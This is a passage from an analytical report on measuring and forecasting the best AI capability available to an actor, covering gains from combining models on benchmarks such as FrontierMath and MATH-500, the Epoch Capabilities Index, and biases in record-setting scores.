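These counts are approximate because many of the problems contained errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a corrected version from June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some "unsolved" problems may have had a wrong answer key. The errors affected both single runs and the pool, so the comparison between them is probably more reliable than either figure.

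Single models have since passed the old pooled count. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version of the same three tiers. On Tier 4, a separate set of research-level problems, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem no AI had solved, which brought the pooled count to 100%.

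Epoch AI reported earlier Tier 4 records in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The first three rows below use 48 private problems, and the last uses the smaller corrected set.

| Record holder on Tier 4 | Best single run | Solved by any model in any run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 13% | 19% | 6 points |
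| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 35% | 4 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 42% | 4 points |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | 100% | 2 points |

The pool was always ahead of the best single model, but its lead on Tier 4 was brief. All models before GPT-5.2 Pro had together solved 13 Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in one run, including four that no earlier model had solved, so pooling every earlier attempt helped less than waiting for one new model. The pool's lead lasted longer on the easier tiers, where GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was still below the pool's 57% from October 2025.

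Pooling also adds little when hardly any model succeeds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs a budget of $300 for each of 68 unsolved math problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two.

### A ceiling set by shared failures

The overlap between models limits what anyone can gain by choosing among their answers. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the limit exactly. Suppose that every available model gives a wrong answer on a share b of the questions. Someone who has to pick one of those answers will be wrong on all of these questions, whatever method they use, so their accuracy cannot exceed

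1 − b.

Suppose the best single model has accuracy a, and b is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Choosing better among the models' answers can then add at most (1 − b) − a to accuracy, which is the share of questions that the best model gets wrong and at least one other model gets right.

Knowing how often pairs of models fail together is not enough to work out b. Here are two invented groups of three models, each answering four questions.

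| Question | Models that fail in group 1 | Models that fail in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | None |

In both groups, every model fails on two questions, and every pair of models fails together on exactly one. But a perfect chooser would get three questions right with group 1 and all four with group 2. On one real benchmark, Josef Chen found that all models failed together about 2.5 times as often as a standard statistical model predicted from how often pairs failed together.

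The study first tested 15 models from nine developers on a mix of four easy benchmarks and on a harder one, MMLU-Pro. It then widened the pool to as many as 67 models from 21 developers, ranging from the leading models of mid-2026 to small open-weight ones. In the table below, "perfect selection" means picking a correct answer whenever any model gave one.

| Test | Models | Best single model | Perfect selection | Gain | All models wrong |
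|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy mix | 15 | 92.3% | 96.7% | 4.4 points | 3.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15 | 85.0% | 97.0% | 12.0 points | 3.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 11.2 points | 5.2% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 9.6 points | 7.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 15.4 points | 0% |

MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are multiple-choice tests, so part of the large gains from combining models on them is probably luck. If ten models guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 94% of the time. When Josef Chen removed the options from 79 of the GPQA questions and asked for written answers, every model failed on ten of the questions. With the options, there had been no question that every model failed.

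Perfect selection also requires someone who already knows the right answers. Real systems use a router, a program that picks a model based on the question. On the easy mix, the study's simplest router scored 90.6% on questions it had not trained on, against 90.1% for the best single model, a difference that could easily be chance. Two more elaborate routers did worse than the best single model. A fourth router, GPT-5 mini with a summary of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model. Josef Chen concludes that when the leading models disagree, the wording of a question reveals little about which one will get it right.

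Some routers do better. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that model rankings change with the budget for each answer. Its router, trained on mathematics, still captured only 14.1% of the possible gain on science questions.

Voting can even lower accuracy. Josef Chen took the majority answer from each of the 455 possible groups of three among the 15 models. On average, the vote was about 2 points less accurate than the group's best member on the easy mix and about 10 points less accurate on MMLU-Pro, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

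### Picking one model or calling them all

Models usually answer with some randomness, so the same model may solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. Someone who sees every model's answer and then picks the best one benefits from lucky tries as well as from real differences in skill. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) measures the two effects separately.

Let p(m) be the probability that model m solves a particular question in one try, and suppose that the models succeed or fail independently. A user who knows these probabilities and picks one model in advance succeeds with probability

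max p(m).

A user who calls every model once and keeps any correct answer succeeds with probability

1 − ∏ₘ (1 − p(m)).

The difference, called the union premium, equals the chance that the best model fails multiplied by the chance that at least one of the others succeeds. If two models have success chances of 0.9 and 0.5, the premium is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points. If both have a chance of 0.5, it is 25 points. The premium is therefore small when the best model is very reliable.

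Teng-Ruei Chen tested three open-weight models on all 500 problems of MATH-500, with 30 tries per problem for each model. Two were NVIDIA reasoning models, Nemotron Nano and Nemotron Super, and each solved 96.1% of the problems on an average try. The third, Meta's older Llama-3.3-70B, solved 76.2%. Choosing the best model for each problem would have raised the success rate from 96.1% to 97.4%. Calling all three would have raised it to 98.0%, so the union premium was about 0.6 points. For pairs of these models, the premium was between 0.2 and 0.5 points.

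In *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) measured a much larger premium on the same problems, 3.5 points, for a weaker pool of 11 small open-weight models. That pool's premium was 0.4 points on an easier set of school mathematics problems and 5.1 on the GPQA science questions. The two studies differed in model strength, number of models and test settings, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but the strong models clearly left less to gain. Even in the strong pool, the premium rose to 1.3 points on the hardest problems and 2.0 on geometry, where all three models were weakest.

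The two Chens' results on MATH-500 are hard to reconcile if b is a fixed property of the problems. In Josef Chen's study, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of the problems tested, although some were far more capable than Nemotron Nano, and the best scored only 83.6%. In Teng-Ruei Chen's study, every problem was solved by at least one of three modest models within 30 tries. The number of tries explains part of this difference. Limits on answer length or strict marking may explain some of the rest, and would make models look weaker and more different from one another than they are. A forecaster should therefore measure shared failures under conditions that a determined user could match, including several tries.

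### Another model or another try

A user could call one model three times instead of calling three models once each. In Teng-Ruei Chen's data, three tries of Nemotron Nano solved 97.99% of the problems, the same share as one try of each of the three models. With two calls, trying Nano twice solved 97.5%, and trying Nano and Super once each solved 97.7%. Nano was also much faster to run than Super, so repeating it was probably cheaper.

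This was a weak test of whether variety helps, however. The two strong models came from the same company, which had built Super from the Llama model that made up the rest of the pool. MATH-500 also left only about 4 points to gain. Three equally strong models from unrelated developers might do better on a harder test. Josef Chen's study provides some evidence for this. It compared combining answers from different models of similar accuracy with combining repeated answers from the best of them. With three answers on each side, the mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average.

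How much a second model adds, compared with a second try by the same model, depends on how each model's failures are spread across questions. Suppose two models each solve half of a set of questions on an average try. If each has a 50% chance on every question, a second try and a second model are equally useful, and either raises the share solved to 75%. But if each model always solves its own half and never the other's, a second try adds nothing, while the second model raises the share solved to 100%.

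OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, suggest that a model's failures can be quite concentrated on particular tasks in practice. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, four independent attempts would have solved about 96%. So there must have been many tasks on which it had almost no chance, and for those the user needs a different model. That model can come from the same developer, since OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 88.0% in one attempt.

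Trying a problem many times also cannot turn a weak model into a strong one. Even with 30 tries per problem, Llama-3.3-70B solved only 91.0% of MATH-500, less than Nemotron Nano solved on average with one try.

### From question sets to misuse

On these benchmarks, calling several models helps only because the researchers have an answer key. A misuser doesn't have one, but can check the results of some subtasks directly. For example, a computer program often either works or visibly fails, so the misuser can collect attempts from several models and keep whatever works, without predicting which model will succeed. In such cases, the poor results of routers and voting matter much less, and the relevant figure is the success rate of calling every model.

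Checks can be misleading, though. *Resample or Reroute?* (Teng-Ruei Chen, 2026) tested two models from the Chinese Qwen family on 152 small programming tasks. In one part of the experiment, 198 of the 1,240 programs that passed a basic set of tests failed stricter hidden tests. Switching to the smaller model when the larger one had produced such a false success could have raised the share of tasks solved by 2.6 percentage points, but only for someone who knew that the program was wrong. Chen also tried two automatic methods for deciding when to try again and when to switch models, but neither did better than always switching.

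Some subtasks are even harder to check. If a test takes weeks, uses up scarce materials or attracts attention, the user gets few tries and gains less from having access to many models.

Long tasks have the opposite effect because they magnify small improvements. Suppose a task consists of 20 independent subtasks, each as hard as an average MATH-500 problem, and the user can recognise every success. Trying each subtask once with Nemotron Nano would complete the task about 45% of the time. Trying all three models on each subtask would raise this to about 67%, even though it raises the success rate on each subtask by less than 2 percentage points. Three tries with Nano alone on each subtask would do just as well, so a large gain over a single attempt does not prove that a second model is necessary.

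A second developer's model is more likely to be worth having when the subtasks come from different fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had a record ECI of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The FrontierMath and MATH-500 results cover only mathematics, so they can't show what a user would gain by using different models for different fields.

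For the same reason, Josef Chen's ceiling applies to each subtask, not to the whole task. If every model fails at the whole task, picking among their finished attempts won't help, but a person who switches models partway through may still succeed.

Question sets also provide little evidence about the effects of imperfect hand-offs or refusals. Imperfect hand-offs between models make combining them less useful, while refusals can make it more useful because a second model may agree to do what the first declines.

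The composite frontier can be far above the best single model or almost level with it. For example, two models might each always fail at one of a task's ten subtasks and have a 0.95 probability of completing each of the other nine. Neither can complete the whole task alone. The pair can't either if both fail at the same subtask, but if they fail at different ones, the pair succeeds about 60% of the time, assuming perfect hand-offs.

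How much combining models adds depends mostly on whether the best accessible models fail at the same subtasks, and then on whether the user can recognise a success and make more attempts. A forecaster can test for shared failures directly by running each leading model several times on every subtask and noting where only one of them ever succeeds. If there are no such subtasks, the best single model, with several attempts at each subtask, is a good stand-in for the combined models.

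## Placing models from different developers on one scale

To find the best model that someone can use, a forecaster needs a measure of capability that works for every developer's models. Published test results don't provide one, because developers choose different tests and score them differently. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists several scoring rules for cybersecurity tests. AISI reports the average result of a single attempt. Anthropic counts a success in any of eight attempts on one of its tests, and OpenAI counts a success in any of twelve on one of its. A model with a 30% chance of completing each task on any single attempt would score 30% with one attempt, 94% with eight and 99% with twelve.

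Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, meaning that the leading models all score close to the maximum. A saturated benchmark can't show which of two strong models is better, and a very hard one can't separate two weak models because both score zero. No single benchmark can therefore show a trend over many years.

### Estimating capability and difficulty together

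Ho and colleagues dealt with both problems by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. Their method resembles item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. The equation is

score(m,b) = σ(a(b) × [C(m) − D(b)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here C(m) is the capability of model m and D(b) is the difficulty of benchmark b, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope a(b) determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability, and it is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are more similar in difficulty. The function σ keeps every expected score between 0 and 100%.

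Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives realistic numbers for two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with a capability of 150, the expected score on ARC-AGI is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 72%.

On WeirdML, the same model should score about 59%. The equation can also be used to estimate capability from a score. A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI has an implied capability of about 150, but one that scores 72% on WeirdML has an implied capability of about 157. This lets us compare the two models even though they never took the same test.

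Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 published scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then chose the 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes that minimized the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The method uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power, so it doesn't assume that newer models are better.

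The comparison depends on overlap in the benchmarks used to test different models. If one group of models had been tested only on one set of benchmarks and a second group only on another, the scores could not show which group was more capable. Models tested on benchmarks from both sets make it possible to compare the groups.

Even with plenty of overlap, the scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. The researchers therefore had to choose two values, and they gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

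### How well one number predicts

On average, the equation explained 81% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. These figures overstate how well the equation would predict new scores, because the researchers had fitted it to the same scores.

They also compared their results with time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest. Estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to capture something that most single benchmarks miss.

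The method is weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data can't show how much more capability a good score would require, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of such tests. The weighting is also somewhat arbitrary. Splitting a benchmark in half and entering each half separately would make it count roughly twice, even though no questions had been added.

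### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the ECI, which used 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Instead of fixing a benchmark's values, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues' figures for these two models were 1.81 and 2.65, so the conversion from their scale is

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81).

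OpenAI's o3, at 2.51, comes out at 146.7. Epoch AI listed it at 146.8 at the end of 2025.

In 2026, Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each model as well as a central estimate. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the extremes carry little information.

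Many models can run at several effort settings, and a higher setting usually means more computing before each answer. Epoch AI's early figures included separate values for different settings, but it now publishes one ECI per model. In the data, the rows for GPT-5.5's lowest and highest effort settings list the same ECI. The leaderboard name usually refers to a high setting. A forecast of misuse should use the best setting, since a misuser can select it too, but the ECI probably overstates the performance available to someone who can only afford the lowest setting.

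Epoch AI estimates all values jointly, so new results for one model can change the values of others. The table compares figures from the end of 2025 with those Epoch AI published in mid-2026.

| Model | ECI, end of 2025 | ECI, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.9 | 150.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.8 |
| GPT-5 (fixed) | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 149.6 |
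| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 | 146.6 |

These changes are small, but they can move a crossing date. Suppose the capability threshold is an ECI of 153.5. On the earlier figures, Gemini 3 Pro crossed it on 18 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 did not cross it. On the later figures, Gemini 3 Pro fell just short and GPT-5.2 crossed it on 11 December. The crossing date moved by only about three weeks, but the first developer to cross changed from Google to OpenAI.

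Larger revisions would matter more. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scored 8.6 points higher, a gain of about one point a month. At that pace, a two-point revision equals about two months of progress. Revisions of this size still happen. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164 when GPT-6 Astra came out, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it 166 in October. A forecaster should therefore take all values from one edition of the index and recalculate past crossing dates when a new edition appears.

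Scores that are both called ECI may not be comparable. Anthropic has built its own version of Epoch AI's index, using about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results link the internal data to the public data, so an ECI score from Anthropic can't simply be added to a series of Epoch AI's scores.

### Time horizons from one evaluator

METR avoids many of these problems by testing models itself on one set of tasks. Its time horizons, measured at a 50% success rate, are easier to interpret than an ECI score such as 154, because a forecaster can state a capability threshold in hours of human work. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

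Relying on one evaluator reduces coverage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may delay measurements or skip some releases because its capacity is limited. If METR skips the first model to cross a threshold, the recorded crossing date will be too late.

A single set of tasks also saturates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. This changed some past estimates, as a new edition of the ECI does. Yet METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger set nearly saturated.

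METR's time horizon estimates become imprecise when a model can solve some of the hardest tasks in the test, because few tasks remain that could show where its ability ends. For Claude Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. If time horizons double every five months, roughly the pace Ho and colleagues inferred from capability scores, the interval covers about a year and a half of progress. We therefore can't tell from METR's result whether the model had crossed a 24-hour threshold.

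### An index for one hazard

A forecaster concerned about a particular hazard can also combine only the tests relevant to it. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI does this for cybersecurity. Epoch AI first uses the older least-squares method to estimate difficulties and slopes for the cyber and general benchmarks together. It then keeps those values fixed and estimates each model's capability again from its cyber scores alone.

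The first version, in June 2026, used about fifteen test suites. It put the version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had used an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Forecasters who treated the two versions of Mythos Preview as the same model would have missed most of the jump.

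The index is narrower than its name suggests because its benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit known software weaknesses. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering weaknesses in source code, and was less sure how much Mythos Preview had improved at this kind of discovery. A threshold based on discovery would need other evidence.

### Why a general index can give the wrong date

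In Ho and colleagues' equation, a model with a higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark, so the equation can't represent two models that are each better at different things. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post that adds human results to the scale, describes an extreme case in which most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on advanced science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The post replaces the single capability number with four.

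The same problem affects estimates of when models cross a threshold. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra overtook Claude Fable 5.1 on the general ECI, by 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. If the software engineering threshold were 165, a forecaster using the general index would conclude that Astra had crossed it and Fable 5.1 had not, when the reverse is true. At a pace of one point a month, Fable 5.1's three-point lead in software engineering amounts to about three months of warning.

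How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones can also depend on the field. They trailed by about four months on the general ECI in the first part of 2026, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months on the Cyber ECI in October.

A general index is still useful when a field has few tests of its own. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, slightly below the 0.79 for those from the same category. (A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks rank all the models in the same order.) Domain indices are also noisier, because Epoch AI requires only two scores in the field.

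These domain indices cannot show whether models are improving faster in one field than in another, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI. If cyber skills were growing twice as fast as general ability, the Cyber ECI would not show it. It can still show when one model jumps ahead of the others.

### Faults in the data

The scores behind all these indices can be biased in favour of particular developers. Companies may publish the results that make their models look best. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running many tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether or not they are flattering. But independent testing doesn't help if a model saw the questions, or very similar ones, during training. Developers can also train models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that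 developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

Missing results cause a different bias. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed one of its simulated network exercises in three out of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. But AISI did not publish the model's average progress, which the Cyber ECI needed, so Epoch AI left out a result that would probably have raised the model's score. The rule requiring four scores between 10% and 90% could also exclude a model that scored above 90% on almost every test. That model would have no ECI until harder tests were available, so the recorded crossing date could be too late.

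Differences in set-up matter most within a single benchmark. If every model gets eight attempts, the method treats the benchmark as easier than it would be with one attempt. But if only one company's models get eight, their extra successes count as capability. For this reason, Epoch AI split one of OpenAI's security tests into two benchmarks after OpenAI changed the set-up between o3 and GPT-5. It can't always do this, and Ho and colleagues note that many of the scores they took from outside sources came from tests that used different supporting software for different models.

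The token limit used in testing can have a large effect on a model's result. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex had a cyber time horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.7 months, so raising the limit was equivalent to about ten months of progress at that rate. Small score differences can also matter on a benchmark with a shallow slope, where scores rise slowly with capability. A rise from 72% to 77% adds more than 3 points to a model's implied ECI on WeirdML, compared with just over 1 point on ARC-AGI.

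A further problem with open-weight models is that the company running the model in a test is often not its developer. Epoch AI's data include copies of Chinese models hosted by the American companies Fireworks and Together. *How far behind are open models?* explains that testers with private questions may prefer outside hosts that promise not to keep any data. If a host runs a compressed copy or uses the wrong settings, the model will score below its real ability. The post says that METR, Epoch AI and its own writers choose hosts carefully, but other testers may not. Misusers can try several hosts or run the model themselves, so a forecaster should use the score from a host that runs the model properly.

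## Building a record of the best model available at each date

Once every model has a score on one scale, a forecaster can work out the highest score available to a given actor at each date. This series is a running maximum, which stays level until a better model becomes available and then rises to that model's score.

### The procedure

1. Choose an actor and write down an access rule, such as "any model that a member of the public can pay to use".
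2. List every model that meets the rule.
3. Give each model the date on which the actor could first use it.
4. Attach each model's score, taking all scores from one edition of one index.
5. Sort the models by date. If several arrive on the same day, keep the one with the highest score.
6. Go through the list in order. If a model's score is higher than the current record, it becomes the new record. Otherwise the record stays as it is.

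If d(a,m) is the date on which actor a can first use model m, the running maximum at date t is

R(a,t) = max C(m) over all m with d(a,m) ≤ t.

Using announcement dates would put some models in the record too early. The July 2026 edition of Epoch AI's data lists OpenAI's o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 but a release date of 16 April 2025. If the record used the publication date, it would rise almost four months too soon, and the previous leader, o1, would have led for three days instead of more than three months. When a company releases a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, the right date also depends on which misuser the forecast is about.

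### The record since August 2025

Epoch AI's newest full table, dated 1 September 2026, lists 78 models released between 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and mid-August 2026. Eight of them set a record. According to the July edition, anyone could pay to use all eight through an API.

| Available from | Model | Developer | ECI | 90% interval | Days as leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | fixed | 61 |
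| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 42 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 28 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 49 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 47 |
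| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | still the record on 1 September |

The last weeks of 2025 show how the procedure works. GPT-5.1, released on 13 November, scored 149.6, so the record stayed at GPT-5 Pro's 150.3. Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 on 18 November. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, scored 150.0, which was below the record. On 11 December, OpenAI released both GPT-5.2, which scored 153.3, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1, so the record rose to 155.1.

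The record has risen since this table. It was 166 in Lee's figures when GPT-6 Astra came out, but those figures come from a later edition, so they don't belong in the same series.

Older editions give a slightly different list of leaders. In the May 2026 edition from Epoch AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the record on 19 February with 156.6 and held it for two weeks. Its score has since fallen to 154.6, below GPT-5.3 Codex, so it no longer appears. ProPakistani reported a week after Claude Fable 5's release that it led GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. Claude Fable 5 dropped off the list in the July edition, when it trailed by 0.3 points, and returned in September with a lead of 0.8.

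Because the record moves in steps, a small revision to a model's score either doesn't change a crossing date or shifts it by a whole step. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.7 in the July edition and 155.1 in the September edition, so the crossing date for a capability threshold of 155 is 5 February 2026 in the July edition and 11 December 2025 in the September edition.

The access rule can matter just as much. Four of the eight record-holders are OpenAI's Pro models, the more expensive versions of its ordinary ones. For an actor who can't use them, the record would pass from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and then Claude Fable 5. The best model available to this actor would reach a threshold of 160 on 9 June 2026, when Fable 5 came out, instead of 23 April.

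### Open-weight models only

To build a record for open-weight models, the forecaster changes only the access rule. The September table has no information on how companies released their models, so the forecaster takes access information from the July edition and scores from the September edition.

| Available from | Model | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 144.8 |
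| 29 September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | 145.0 |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 146.1 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 146.5 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 148.2 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 151.0 |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | 152.0 |

All the leading models came from Chinese companies. One of them, Kimi K2 Thinking, has a licence that restricts its use, but the model still belongs in the record because a misuser is unlikely to obey a licence.

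Gaps in the access information can change this record. The July edition leaves the access entry for Z.AI's GLM-5.1 blank. If its weights were public when it came out on 7 April, the record reached 150.9 that day, 13 days before Kimi K2.6 raised it to 151.0. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July and scored 157.3, would raise the record by more than five points, but only from the day anyone could download its weights, which may not be the day Moonshot AI began selling access to it.

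### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then until June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Among these, o1 led the longest (98 days), followed by o1-mini (96) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84).

The September edition also gives 17 leaders after GPT-4 and a median of about seven weeks, although its list differs slightly because it includes Claude Fable 5. At this rate, a forecaster who updates the record every three months will usually find that the leader has changed once or twice.

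The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* attributes the faster turnover to much fiercer competition. That is probably part of the explanation, but companies also release models that beat their own previous best. In four of the seven changes since August 2025, one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI held the record for 283 of the 306 days between the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, and Google held it for the other 23.

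Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 as leader with a score only 0.3 points higher, and the interval was more than ten times as wide as that lead. Some of the 17 changes may therefore reflect errors in the scores rather than real differences between models.

### Why the highest score tends to be too high

A model's score is its true capability plus some error. The record at each date is the highest score so far, which often comes from a capable model whose error happened to be positive. So even if each score is right on average, the record tends to be too high.

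If five models all have a true capability of 160, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the five scores will average about 162.3. The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the 2.3-point excess equals about two months of progress.

More generally, for n equally good models with independent errors of standard deviation σ, the expected excess is

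k(n) × σ,

where k is 0.56 for two models, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. An error of 2 points is realistic. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval is 6.4 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of just under 2 if the errors are normal.

The highest score overstates the best model's capability by more when other models are nearly as good. With errors of 2 points, the higher of two equally good models' scores is 1.1 points too high on average. If one model is really 6 points better than the other, the excess is only 0.02 points. The dozens of weaker models in Epoch AI's table therefore add very little to the excess. But the top four models in September, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were within 1.5 points of each other.

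This bias makes estimated crossing dates too early. Suppose the threshold is 160 and five models all have a true capability of 158. Each has a 16% chance of scoring above 160 by luck, but the chance that at least one does is 58%.

### Shared errors

The calculation above assumes independent errors, but leading models share some errors because they are tested on many of the same benchmarks. If the index overestimates how hard one of these benchmarks is, every model that does well on it gets too high a score. The scale can also cause shared error, because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150. If GPT-5 happened to score low on its tests, all later models look too far ahead of it.

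A shared error moves all the contenders up or down together, so it can't help one of them overtake another. If ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors, the expected excess becomes

k(n) × σ × √(1 − ρ).

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess in the five-model example falls from 2.3 points to 1.2. The shared part of the error still shifts the whole record, and comparing the models with each other can't reveal that shift.

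The bias in the real record may be smaller than the independent case suggests. If the four leading models in September were equally good and had independent errors of 1.8 points, their highest and lowest scores would differ by 3.7 points on average. They differed by 1.4, and a gap that small would occur only about one time in twenty. But this is weak evidence, because scores picked out as a cluster after they are seen will be close together.

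Revisions provide another check, because scores that set records by luck should fall as more test results come in. The May edition has six records after GPT-5 Pro's. By the September edition, the two Google scores had fallen and the four OpenAI scores had risen, with an average rise of 0.3 points. This doesn't rule out the bias either, since the two editions probably share most of their test results, including any lucky ones.

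The individual ECI scores contain a similar bias. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index uses each model's highest score on every benchmark across different effort settings and hosting companies, so models tested more often tend to score higher. If three settings are equally good and each result has an independent error of 2 percentage points, the highest result will be 1.7 points too high on average, while a model tested at only one setting gets no such advantage.

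### Corrections

One correction, called shrinkage, pulls each score towards the average for comparable models. If τ is the standard deviation of the models' true capabilities and σ is that of the errors, the corrected score keeps

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

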